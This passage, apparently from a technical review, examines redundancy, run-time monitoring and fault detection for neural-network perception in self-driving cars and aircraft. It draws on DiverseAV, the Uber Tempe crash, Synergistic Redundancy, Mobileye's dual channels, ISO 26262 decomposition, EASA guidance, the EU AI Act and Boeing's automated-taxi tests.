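The main drawback is that each copy receives pictures half as often. The simulated cameras took 40 pictures a second, so each copy received one every 50 milliseconds, and a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel 1 metre between them. At ten pictures a second, as in the earlier examples, the car would travel 4 metres. In the tests without faults, the car stayed within half a metre of its usual path.

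#### Detecting a fault from the commands

DiverseAV compares the copies' throttle, brake and steering commands. If $u_t$ is the command for picture $t$, two successive commands come from different copies, and their average difference over a window of $w$ pictures is

$$D = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=1}^{w} |u_{t+1} - u_t|$$

The system raises an alarm if $D$, the average difference between consecutive commands, exceeds a limit. For throttle commands of 0.50, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.53, $D$ is about 0.02. If a fault affects only the second copy and makes the commands alternate between 0.50 and 0.20, $D$ is 0.30.

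Jha and colleagues set the limits by driving three long routes without faults and recording the largest differences. They kept separate limits for different speeds and accelerations, because the copies' outputs naturally differ more at some moments, such as when one copy has just begun to brake. A window of three pictures worked best.

#### The fault-injection tests

They then tested the system in the CARLA simulator in three dangerous situations: a car ahead brakes hard, a car cuts in, and two cars collide ahead. In each run they injected one fault. A transient fault corrupted the result of a single instruction, and a permanent one corrupted every result of one type of instruction. They left out memory faults, which they assumed error-correcting codes would handle.

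| Fault in the graphics processor | Runs | Software crashed or hung | Collision | Left its path by more than 2 metres, without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | 1,500 | 125 | 2 | 4 |
| Permanent | 1,539 | 247 | 17 | 14 |

Crashes and hangs are the easier problem, because a heartbeat like the drone's reveals them. Faults in the ordinary processor often crashed the software but never caused a collision or a large deviation. This result is weak evidence about other vehicles, because this software did nearly all its driving calculations on the graphics processor.

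For comparison, Jha and colleagues tested two other detectors. One watched a single copy for sudden changes in its commands. The other compared two copies that received the same pictures on separate processors:

| Arrangement | Share of dangerous runs detected | Share of alarms that concerned dangerous runs |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 52% | 17% |
| Two copies, same pictures, separate processors | 84% | 18% |
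| DiverseAV | 87% | 87% |

DiverseAV usually raised an alarm well over a second before the collision, enough time for a backup to start braking. But it missed about one dangerous run in eight. Jha and colleagues emphasize that only 4 of 3,189 experiments ended in a missed hazard, a figure that is low mainly because most injected faults did no harm.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the two separate processors, because most of their "false" alarms were responses to real faults that had not endangered the car during a run of 30 to 60 seconds. Such a fault may be safe to ignore if it is transient, but a permanently damaged circuit might still cause a collision in a later situation.

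DiverseAV raised no alarms in 150 runs without faults. Those runs total at most two and a half hours of driving, so the true rate could still be one false alarm an hour.

Even the two copies that received the same pictures did not produce bit-identical outputs when neither had a fault, because of small differences in timing and processing. Engineers who run complex driving software twice may therefore need to allow some difference between the outputs, whether or not they vary the input.

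Later methods introduce the differences at other points. Andriotis and colleagues control which circuits each run uses, which DiverseAV leaves to chance. Caro and colleagues alter a single picture, so their method doesn't depend on a high camera rate, but each extra run needs more computing. *NAPER* (2025) replaces identical copies with different models. It reports 40 per cent faster operation than triple redundancy and 4.2 per cent higher accuracy, and it restores a damaged model without interrupting the others.

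### Checking the arithmetic without a second run

Most of a network's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and engineers can check a multiplication with far less effort than repeating it. Liu and colleagues describe a method based on checksums. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5\\ 6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}17\\ 39\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of the first table add up to 4 and 6, and $4 \times 5 + 6 \times 6 = 56$. The two results, 17 and 39, must also add up to 56. If a fault turns 39 into 47, the sum is 64 and the check fails. A table with a thousand rows needs only one extra row, although rounding may make the two sums differ slightly even without a fault.

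Another option is to repeat only the layers where faults do the most damage. Both methods protect against errors only in the parts of the calculation they cover.

### Mistakes that both runs repeat

Caro and colleagues present semantic redundancy as protection against hardware faults and also against the network's own inaccuracies. The second claim is plausible for borderline cases. If a detector gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.48 in the original image and 0.53 in a shifted one, the second run finds someone the first missed.

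Running a network twice is much less likely to catch an error caused by something the network never learned. Suppose a detector was trained without images of people in work clothes and gives a road worker a confidence of 0.05. Shifting the image by 5 pixels for the second run might raise this to 0.07, still far below the detection threshold. Because both runs use the same weights, both miss the worker, and the matching results may be mistaken for confirmation that the road is empty. The same limitation applies to DiverseAV, whose tests excluded errors caused by unfamiliar inputs.

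Nagao and Machida's coverage figures give some idea of the difference. With a second camera, the same detector repeated about four-fifths of its errors, while a different detector repeated only about half of them. Moving a camera by 30 centimetres or more probably changes the image more than shifting it by 5 pixels does, so a detector may repeat even more of its errors after a slight alteration.

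Separately trained networks also fail on some of the same inputs, as another SAFEXPLAIN experiment shows. In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Aldomà, Brando and colleagues (2024) trained three small networks to read German traffic signs. A selector accepts or rejects the first network's answer. If it rejects the answer, the picture goes to a second network trained on such rejected pictures, and then, if necessary, to a third. If the last selector also rejects the picture, the system gives no answer and can slow the vehicle down.

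The third network misclassified 87 per cent of the pictures it received that both earlier networks had misclassified, and 75 per cent of the others it received. All three networks misclassified 2,144 of the 12,630 test pictures. The networks were weak, with the first classifying only 62.5 per cent of the signs correctly, so these percentages do not apply to a modern detector.

Refusing to answer brought most of the safety gain:

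| System | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| First network and its selector | 52.7% | 5.5% | 41.7% |
| All three networks and selectors | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |

The second and third networks answered about a third of the pictures the first selector had rejected. About one in six of these answers was wrong, so the full system made more errors than the first network and its selector made on their own. A vehicle that can safely slow down at an unreadable sign might do better with one network and a cautious selector, while a vehicle that has to keep moving would benefit more from the extra answers.

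## A second obstacle detector for automated driving

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own driving system, with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, to the car, a Volvo XC90. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US accident report, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

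The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second (45 miles an hour) on a dry, lit road. It detected the woman early, but the software kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
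| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

After each change, the software did not use the object's earlier positions. Without them, it usually treated the object as stationary. Once it had a few new positions, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

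The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to soften an impact. The system therefore sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 17 metres per second.

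The operator had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB names her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing cause.

### The brake that Uber had switched off

The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals. The car's brake unit also had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems.

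Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with the emergency brake enabled. The brake acted 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 4.5 metres per second. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the brake was meant to work for pedestrians only up to 43 miles an hour, slightly slower than the car was going. A track test by Thatcham Research in Britain gives some independent support, since the same car model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

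The Volvo brake would have acted only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so most of its advantage would have come from braking hard at once. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the woman 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation shows that immediate braking within Uber's limits would still have left an impact speed of about 15 metres per second, because those limits let the deceleration increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. With that rate limit four times as high, as Uber later set it, the impact speed would have been about 10 metres per second. A second detector therefore also needs its own authority to brake hard.

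### Asking only whether something is there

In *Synergistic Redundancy*, Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) cite the Tempe crash as one of those that led to their design. The group includes Sha, whose work on Simplex began in the 1990s. They argue that neural detectors combine finding an obstacle with identifying it, so an error in identifying it can interfere with finding it. A car can often avoid a collision without identifying the obstacle.

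The mission layer does all the driving. In the experiments it is Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, which relies heavily on neural networks. The safety layer contains only software that engineers can analyse and verify. Its main part is Depth Clustering, a geometric algorithm that finds obstacles in lidar readings without identifying what they are.

The safety layer cannot follow a route or steer around anything. Bansal and colleagues gave up on a full safe controller because, in their view, nobody had managed to build one for a car without reproducing most of the driving software. Theirs only has to bring the car to a safe state, and it decides when to do so as follows:

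1. Both layers list the obstacles they have found.
2. If the mission layer has found everything on the safety layer's list, it stays in control.
3. If it has missed an obstacle, the safety layer calculates whether the car and the obstacle could meet before the car can stop.
4. If they could, the safety layer applies the emergency brake. Otherwise, it only reports the missed obstacle to the mission layer, which can then examine that part of the picture more closely.

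The exchange could also make the mission layer faster. The safety layer took 7 milliseconds on average to find obstacles, compared with 69 for the corresponding step in Apollo, so its output can determine which parts of a picture the neural networks process first. If this made the networks miss something elsewhere, the safety layer could still detect it.

The second step is the weak point. Bansal and colleagues describe a deer that jumps in front of the car. If the mission layer misses the deer, the safety layer brakes. Once the mission layer detects it, the safety layer releases its override, even if the car then hits the deer. They argue that hitting the deer may be better than hitting another vehicle, and that the safety layer can't judge which is worse.

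At Tempe, Uber's software had the woman on its list of obstacles throughout, under changing labels, but predicted her path wrongly. The published version of Synergistic Redundancy might therefore have found no missing obstacle and let the car continue. The Volvo brake follows a simpler rule, which was better in this case because it calls for braking when a collision is predicted, whatever the main system has found.

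### From detection range to safe speed

The safety layer can guarantee detection because its algorithm is simple enough to analyse. For the lidar in the simulator, Bansal and colleagues derive that it always detects an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$, both in metres, if

$$y \ge 0.037x - 0.034$$

The detector may also detect obstacles further away, but without a guarantee. The guarantee reaches further for taller obstacles because they cross more of the lidar's beams. It also requires that the obstacle is wider than the gap between neighbouring beams, that the obstacle is beyond the point where the lowest beam meets the ground, and that each beam returns from the first solid thing it meets.

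The guaranteed range $R$ limits how fast the car may go. With braking deceleration $a$, a total delay $L$ and a safety margin $m$, the car can stop in time if

$$vL + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le R - m$$

and the highest speed that satisfies this is

$$v_{\max} = -aL + \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2a(R-m)}$$

Suppose the lowest obstacle that matters is the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high. The guaranteed range is then $(0.75 + 0.034)/0.037 = 21.2$ metres. Bansal and colleagues assume a margin of 0.1 metres, which leaves 21.1 metres for stopping. They also assume a delay of 0.01 seconds and braking at 7.5 metres per second squared. At 17.71 metres per second (64 kilometres an hour), the car travels 0.2 metres during the delay and 20.9 metres while braking, which uses all of the available distance.

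Other heights give very different limits under the same assumptions:

| Obstacle height | Guaranteed detection range | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 m (a standing adult) | 46.9 m | 26.4 m/s |
| 0.75 m (the back of a car) | 21.2 m | 17.7 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 14.4 m | 14.6 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 9.0 m | 11.5 m/s |

The assumed delay is too short. In Bansal and colleagues' own measurements, finding the obstacles took up to 38 milliseconds and checking for faults took up to 10 more. Together, these delays lower the limit for the 0.75-metre obstacle to 17.4 metres per second. If the lidar scan, the data transfer and the brakes brought the total delay to half a second, the limit would fall to 14.4 metres per second.

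Even so, a formula like this is easier to defend than the speed zones that Nesti and colleagues set by experiment for their rover. Engineers can calculate how much a better lidar or a faster computer would help. They still have to choose the height of the lowest obstacle that matters, and reducing it from 0.75 to 0.3 metres would cut the car's speed by a third.

### What the simulation tested

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator with a stationary vehicle in the car's path. The car started at one of eight speeds, from 5 to 40 metres per second, and one of ten distances, from 10 to 100 metres. They repeated each combination ten times, which made 800 runs for each of four set-ups:

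- Apollo drove alone.
- Apollo crashed at the start, so the car braked immediately, which gave the best braking response to compare with.
- Apollo ran, but an injected fault made the obstacle count as missed, so the safety layer had to brake as soon as it detected it.
- The complete system ran without injected faults.

Below the limit of 17.71 metres per second, the safety layer did as well with the injected fault as immediate braking, so the late start made no difference at those speeds. But only three of the eight speeds (5, 10 and 15 metres per second) were below the limit, and the next was 20, so the runs are as consistent with a limit of 16 or 19 as with one of 17.71.

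Above the limit, the car sometimes stopped in time. The lidar may have detected the obstacle beyond the guaranteed range, or a false detection may have made the car brake early. In some runs, the complete system let Apollo pass the obstacle instead of stopping the car.

The only obstacle was a parked vehicle, and the runs included no pedestrians, moving traffic or bad weather. Bansal and colleagues excluded runs in which the car became unstable and left the road, which happened mostly at high speeds. Both layers ran on the same computer, so the experiment did not test whether the safety layer would keep working if the mission layer's software crashed or became overloaded.

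### Low obstacles, fog and needless stops

The guarantee may not cover a low obstacle at any distance. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a lidar whose lowest beam meets the ground 6.7 metres from the car, so the guarantee begins only beyond that point. If the lidar in the simulator had the same gap, the guarantee would never cover an obstacle 0.2 metres high, because its range for that height is only 6.3 metres. They suggest covering the gap with extra short-range lidars or proximity sensors. A narrow post of any height can also stand between two beams at a distance.

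Fog breaks the condition that every beam returns from the first solid thing it meets. The droplets absorb and scatter the light, so too little of it returns from distant obstacles. Bansal and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the lidar's range is inversely proportional to how strongly the air weakens the beam, which they typically put at 0.1 for clear air, 1 for haze and 10 for fog. A lidar that reaches 100 metres in clear air would reach 10 metres in haze and 1 metre in fog. Under their other assumptions, the car could drive at 12 metres per second in haze but only 3.6 in fog, and a detection gap of several metres near the car would rule out even the lower speed.

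The car has to measure the thickness of the fog to apply the rule, and Bansal and colleagues leave that measurement to other work. If slowing down is not enough, the safety layer signals the mission layer to pull over. Pulling over is gentler than an emergency stop in the middle of the road, but it relies on the neural networks just when the safety layer can no longer check them.

Fog, rain and dust can also reflect light and look like obstacles. Bansal and colleagues say that these reflections mostly occur within about 30 centimetres of the lidar. They regard needless braking as a loss of performance that does not affect safety, which is hard to accept for a car in traffic. Borg and colleagues, who designed SMIRK, treated needless braking as potentially fatal, and Uber, too, introduced its one-second pause because it feared violent reactions to false alarms. According to NTSB, Uber's test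 cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while in self-driving mode, and 25 of these were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle struck the test car. NTSB does not attribute the collisions to needless braking, but they show how often other drivers fail to stop behind such a car.

A lidar that detects objects standing on the road will not find dangers such as a missing manhole cover or a patch of ice. Ice would also make the stopping distance longer than the one used to set the speed limit. The limit is also based on the assumption that the obstacle is not moving towards the car. At 17.7 metres per second the car needs 2.4 seconds to stop, and in that time an oncoming car at 15 metres per second covers another 35 metres. The two would need about 56 metres between them, but the guarantee for a car 1.5 metres high extends only to 41 metres.

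### Making the controller assume the worst

A driving system can detect an obstacle but get its position wrong. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, address this problem for a car that keeps to its lane while following another vehicle. They change the information that passes between the neural networks and the controller, without modifying either.

They first learned how the networks' errors behave. In a simulator, they recorded about 5,000 pairs of true situations and network outputs in 20 kinds of weather, and used them to train a Bayesian neural network. Its weights are random quantities instead of fixed numbers, so querying it repeatedly with the same output gives a spread of situations that could have produced that output.

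While the car is driving, the system picks the riskiest of these situations and gives it to the controller. If the perception networks report a gap of 30 metres to the vehicle ahead, but the true gap could be anything from 24 to 32 metres, the controller acts as if it were 24. The Bayesian network receives only the perception networks' output, not the weather, so it gives the same range for the same output in clear air and in fog.

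Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if three assumptions hold:

- The controller would keep the car safe if perception were perfect.
- The true situation is always among the possible ones.
- Any action that is safe in the riskier of two situations is also safe in the less risky one.

The third assumption is reasonable for the gap ahead, since braking enough for a vehicle at 24 metres is also enough for one at 32. It is doubtful for steering, where the car may be, for example, either 1.2 metres left of the lane's centre or 1.1 metres right of it. The left position is riskier, but steering right to correct for it could take the car out of the lane if the car is on the right.

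They tested the method in the CARLA simulator in 54 scenarios, combining three stretches of road, six kinds of weather and three steering programs. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the neural networks, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios and left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the nine remained safe. In those 33, the car took on average 2.8 per cent longer to finish than with perfect perception. The delay was about 2.6 per cent in clear weather, where the car was safe without the correction, and about the same in the mildest fog and rain.

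The second assumption did not hold in the 12 scenarios that still failed, because the true situation fell outside the predicted spread. It also failed for 8.8 per cent of the separate test data. At ten pictures a second, that would be nearly one wrong spread every second, although a small error need not cause an accident. The results also depended heavily on the steering program. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one program, 12 with another and 6 with the third, even though all three programs were safe with perfect perception.

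Compared with Synergistic Redundancy, the method handles errors of distance and position that a list of obstacles would not reveal, and it rarely has to intervene drastically. But the part that limits the danger is itself a neural network. Like a monitor for unfamiliar images, it depends on its training data, so engineers have no guarantee that its spread will be wide enough on a new road. It would also handle a missed pedestrian poorly, because an empty road and an overlooked person can produce the same output. The spread would have to include a pedestrian on nearly every empty road, or the car would sometimes drive on towards a person.

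### Parallel systems in companies' cars

When Uber resumed tests on public roads in December 2018, it left Volvo's emergency brake on. It had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system has priority when both command braking. It also removed the one-second pause, and its software now kept an object's history when the classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

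Uber also told NTSB that removing the pause had not increased false alarms. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour, where stops are short and other traffic is slow, so its report is little evidence about needless braking at the speed of the Tempe crash.

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, goes further by building two complete perception channels. Its *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* describes one that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each builds its own model of the surroundings, and Mobileye applies its driving rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, to each model separately. The finished car relies mainly on the camera channel, with the other as a safety backup. To check that each channel can work alone, the company ran two fleets of development cars, one without radar or lidar and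 one without cameras.

Uber's software at Tempe combined the sensors' data into one model of the surroundings. The radar detected the woman first and estimated her speed, but when the lidar reported an unknown object 0.4 seconds later, the software treated it as new and could not determine its speed. A separate radar and lidar channel could still make this mistake, because both sensors would feed the same model. The camera channel would at least have its own record of her movement, if it could detect her in the dark. In Uber's recordings, she became visible to the forward camera only about two seconds before impact.

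Mobileye's *True Redundancy* makes a strong claim about testing. A system that combines its sensors before building a model would need hundreds of millions of hours of data for each software update, while two separate channels need only tens of thousands. The arithmetic works if the channels fail independently. If each has a dangerous failure in one of every 10,000 hours, both fail in the same hour with a probability of

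$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}$$

But if one in a hundred of the camera channel's failures coincides with a failure of the other channel, both fail once in a million hours, a hundred times as often. Cameras and lidar probably share fewer failures than Knight and Leveson's programs did, but bad weather or a mistake in the driving rules could affect both channels. Tens of thousands of hours are enough to estimate how often each channel fails alone, but far too few to measure such rare joint failures.

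The multiplication also assumes that the car reacts when either channel reports a danger, which means reacting to the false alarms of both.

Mobileye has also published an unedited video of a robotaxi using both channels to drive through Jerusalem at night. It shows the combined system handling a difficult city, but a single drive contains too few dangerous moments to show how often one channel detects what the other misses. To measure that, engineers would need records of what each channel missed on the same roads at the same time, which two fleets driving separately cannot supply.

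## What safety standards and regulators accept

Biondi and colleagues argued that engineers could leave the neural controllers out of certification, the process by which an authority approves a design as safe. The authority would have to accept that certifying the hypervisor, the monitor and the safe controller is enough. Aviation practice and the main car safety standard both allow less strict requirements for a part covered by a protective architecture, but only under certain conditions.

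### The level that the network still has to reach

Under the aviation practice that Fenn and colleagues describe, a monitor and backup at level A can lower the network's own level from A to C, but no further. The network must still meet certification requirements, though less strict ones. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have reached level C with some learned software, so this requirement alone does not rule out the design.

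The reduction in level requires the monitor to detect every failure of the network, and it is doubtful that this condition can be met. It also requires that no failure of the network disable the monitor, which isolation can probably ensure. Finally, designers may claim the reduction only once. If they have already lowered the level of a taxiing system because the aircraft carries two of them, they cannot use the monitor to lower the network's level again.

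Small design choices can undo the benefit. For example, if the monitor receives images that the network's own software has cropped and rescaled, that software must also meet level A, because an error in it would corrupt the monitor's input.

A network gets no reduction when a conventional lookup table handles the situations in which it performs poorly. Nothing checks the network in other situations, so Fenn and colleagues treat the pair as a single unprotected channel.

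They also doubt that aviation would accept a method proposed for self-driving cars. The method replaces an uncertain estimate with a worst-case value but allows more uncertainty when the situation seems harmless. Aircraft rules require safety margins for conditions that nobody foresaw, and this method reduces the margin when the computer classifies the situation as harmless.

### How ISO 26262 divides a requirement

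ISO 26262 grades safety requirements for cars from A (least strict) to D (strictest), the reverse of aviation's order. A requirement rated QM falls below A and needs only ordinary quality management.

Engineers may divide one requirement between two redundant elements, a step called decomposition:

| Level of the original requirement | Permitted divisions |
|---|---|
| D | D + QM, C + A, or B + B |
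| C | C + QM, or B + A |
| B | B + QM, or A + A |
| A | A + QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to 4 for D, each pair adds up to the original level.

D + QM is the closest equivalent to the Pisa claim. The neural controller gets QM, and the conventional part, which is the monitor with its safe controller, gets D. But each element must satisfy the original requirement on its own. If the requirement is to avoid hitting people, the conventional part must do so without relying on the network. Dividing the requirement into B + B requires less evidence about the conventional part, but then the network has to reach level B.

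The two elements must also be independent, and engineers must show this by analysing how the elements could fail together. If the analysis does not show independence, both elements must meet the original level. Knight and Leveson's experiment shows why this evidence is needed.

A hypervisor supplies only part of the evidence needed for decomposition. It provides what ISO 26262 calls freedom from interference, which is enough for a music player and a braking program to share a chip. Decomposition also requires that no common cause can make both elements fail, and a hypervisor does not stop a misleading image that reaches both virtual machines from doing so.

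### Two channels behind one camera

Suppose a car must brake for anyone standing in its lane, and this requirement is rated level D. Engineers split it into two level B requirements, one for a neural detector and one for a classical program that looks for upright shapes. The two have different code and developers and run on separate processors, but they share a camera.

Let each channel miss one person in 1,000 for reasons of its own, independently of the other. Let the camera deliver a useless picture in one encounter in 10,000. The chance that both channels miss the person is then about

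$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} + \frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{9{,}900}$$

Without the shared camera, the probability of a joint failure would be one in a million. Making the neural detector ten times better would reduce joint failures by less than 1 per cent, because the camera causes nearly all of them.

The engineers can keep the camera, its cable and its picture memory at level D and divide the requirement only after that point. A counter in each picture then reveals a frozen image, and a checksum reveals a corrupted one. These measures deal with malfunctions, which ISO 26262 covers. Glare from a low sun can still blind both channels, even when the camera is well built and working as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind.

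A check for glare could make the car slow down, but it would cause some needless delays. If the classical channel used a radar instead, the channels would no longer share a camera. The analysis would then cover whatever they still share, such as the power supply or the written requirement.

### Standards, guidance and law

The documents that deal with neural networks differ in how much force they have:

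| Document | Date and status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Published December 2024 | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI | Published January 2024 | Voluntary, contains no requirements |
| EASA Concept Paper on AI | Issue 2 in March 2024, proposed Issue 3 in June 2026 | Guidance |
| EASA's proposed AI specifications, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025, still a proposal in September 2026 | None yet |
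| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Act in force since August 2024, duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Binding, but indirect for cars, trains and aircraft |

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the car standards to learned components. It includes redundancy and monitoring among the measures against a network's errors, and it covers observation of the system once cars are on the road. It also requires a safety argument about the component itself, including its training data and tests, so a carmaker who follows it cannot rely on the monitor alone for its safety argument.

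ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses supervising an AI component with a conventional function that keeps the system within safe limits, switching to a backup, and combining diverse models. Its classification of uses closely fits the Pisa claim. One class covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for instance by placing more frequent demands on it. Another covers AI separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function. A neural controller under a Simplex monitor belongs in the first class because each of its errors places a demand on the safe controller.

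ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to the technical report, was still a draft in early 2025. It is meant to turn this discussion into requirements, with guidance and worked examples. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, is more restrictive. Assessors read its 2010 edition as advising against AI even for diagnosing faults, which pushes designers towards a conventional monitor that has to meet the safety requirements for both itself and the network.

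#### European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects evidence about the network as well as the system around it. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they verified that a model handles new inputs and disturbances, and how they will detect declining performance in service. It also asks for a workable human role that includes alerts, override and recovery, and warns that placing a person in the loop is not enough.

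EASA accepts an argument much closer to the Pisa argument for software tools that aviation organisations use in their work. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This condition is as strict as the one for a level A monitor, but it is easier to meet in an office, where an engineer can spend a day checking a result, than in a cockpit.

According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposed specifications cover only AI that assists people or works in a team with them and is trained by supervised or unsupervised learning. They don't yet cover reinforcement learning, which was used to train the network on Nesti and colleagues' rover, or advanced automation with little or no human involvement. EASA explores such automation in the proposed Issue 3 of its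 Concept Paper.

A second proposal would carry the general specifications into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, but it had not appeared by 10 September, when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on the agency's progress.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It allows developers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. It does not require a run-time monitor, and a system with a backup must still meet the accuracy requirement.

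Article 15 of the EU AI Act affects cars, trains and aircraft only through their own safety laws. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future rules take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response. A manufacturer therefore cannot get an aircraft approved by showing that its backup satisfies Article 15.

A warehouse robot comes under a different law, the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. It treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component, which would include the monitor's software.

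### Boeing's taxi tests with the European regulator

Boeing and EASA have tried out future requirements on a real system. Boeing says the two studied an aircraft that taxis by itself between the gate and the runway. A learned perception system detects and classifies objects and markings, then passes the results to a control system that operates the nosewheel, engines and brakes. Pilots oversee the whole system. The partners assessed two ways of operating it, and EASA planned to use the experience to improve its Concept Paper.

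In 2025 Boeing tested its taxi technology in a single-engine Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. According to Boeing (2025), engineers in a trailer transcribed air traffic control instructions and sent them digitally to the aircraft. The crew accepted each instruction, then either followed it by hand or let the automatic system steer. The team added simulated airport activity because the real runway had far less traffic than a busy airport's.

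In *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, Warwick links the Caravan demonstrations to the EASA partnership and adds that they included an experimental machine-learning system for runway safety. Boeing staff presented the project, named BEACON, in a two-hour session at EASA's annual AI conference in August 2025 (EASA, 2025).

The tests settled little about certification. In June 2025 Boeing was still analysing the data and described the tests as a step towards more realistic ones. Its account includes no error rates and mentions no approval. The fallback was a pilot who monitored the aircraft and could take over, so the tests did not show whether a regulator would accept an automatic monitor and safe controller instead. They did serve the partnership's purpose of giving EASA a concrete system against which to check its draft requirements.

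### Can the architecture carry the argument?

Fenn and colleagues find the evidence that run-time assurance works in aviation compelling, and cite the F-16 system that overrides the pilot near the ground. That system works without anyone having to certify the pilot's every decision. But the ground is an unusually easy hazard to monitor, because the computer can compare the flight path with a stored terrain map and doesn't have to interpret images.

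How far such a result carries over depends on the monitor and the safe controller. Let the network make $e$ dangerous errors an hour, of which the monitor misses a share $m$. Let the monitor also trigger $f$ needless takeovers an hour, and let a share $q$ of all takeovers go wrong. Dangerous outcomes then occur at a rate of roughly

$$e\,m + (e+f)\,q$$

per hour. If the monitor provably misses nothing and the safe controller always succeeds, $m$ and $q$ are zero and the quality of the network makes no difference to safety. The supporters are right in that case, and Sha's rule for a well-understood physical system aims at it.

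For a camera network, neither figure is likely to be zero. Suppose the network makes one dangerous error in 100 hours, the monitor misses one error in 1,000, needless takeovers happen once an hour, and one takeover in 10,000 goes wrong. Dangerous outcomes then occur about once every 9,000 hours, and about nine-tenths of them follow needless takeovers. A stop on a motorway can go wrong even if the safe controller works as intended.

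Reducing needless takeovers to one in 1,000 hours would lengthen the interval to about 90,000 hours. Most of the remaining danger would come from errors that the monitor misses, so reducing it further would take a better monitor or a better network. A regulator who wants to know the total danger has to ask how often the network errs, so the safety argument depends on the network again.

Switching from the network to backup software can itself be dangerous because the aircraft or other system may suddenly behave differently. Designers usually add a network because it does something better than the old software, so the backup won't behave the same way. Engineers also need to know where the network performs poorly in order to build the monitor. They learn this by testing the network, but Fenn and colleagues point out that they may do that work to a lower standard than the monitor requires, so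 a level A monitor could depend on level C test results.

#### Functions without a conventional substitute

In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2020), Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues wrote that nothing else seemed close to deep networks at detecting and classifying objects. Joby Aviation, which develops electric aircraft, uses machine learning in its automated flight system only to navigate without GPS, detect obstacles and recognise terrain, according to a speaker in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*. Restricting networks to the tasks that need them is sensible, but a conventional backup is hardest to build for those tasks.

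Forsberg and colleagues, who include engineers at the aircraft maker Saab, worked out what protection a network would need if it guided an aircraft to a runway by camera. Their design has:

- three kinds of camera, one for visible light and two for different infrared bands, because no single kind sees through snow, fog and heavy rain
- a second detector that estimates how uncertain the main network is
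- a small network that looks for the effects of transient hardware faults
- a record of earlier outputs, to expose sudden changes
- a conventional program that finds the runway's outline
- a further redundant system, in case a fault affects everything above.

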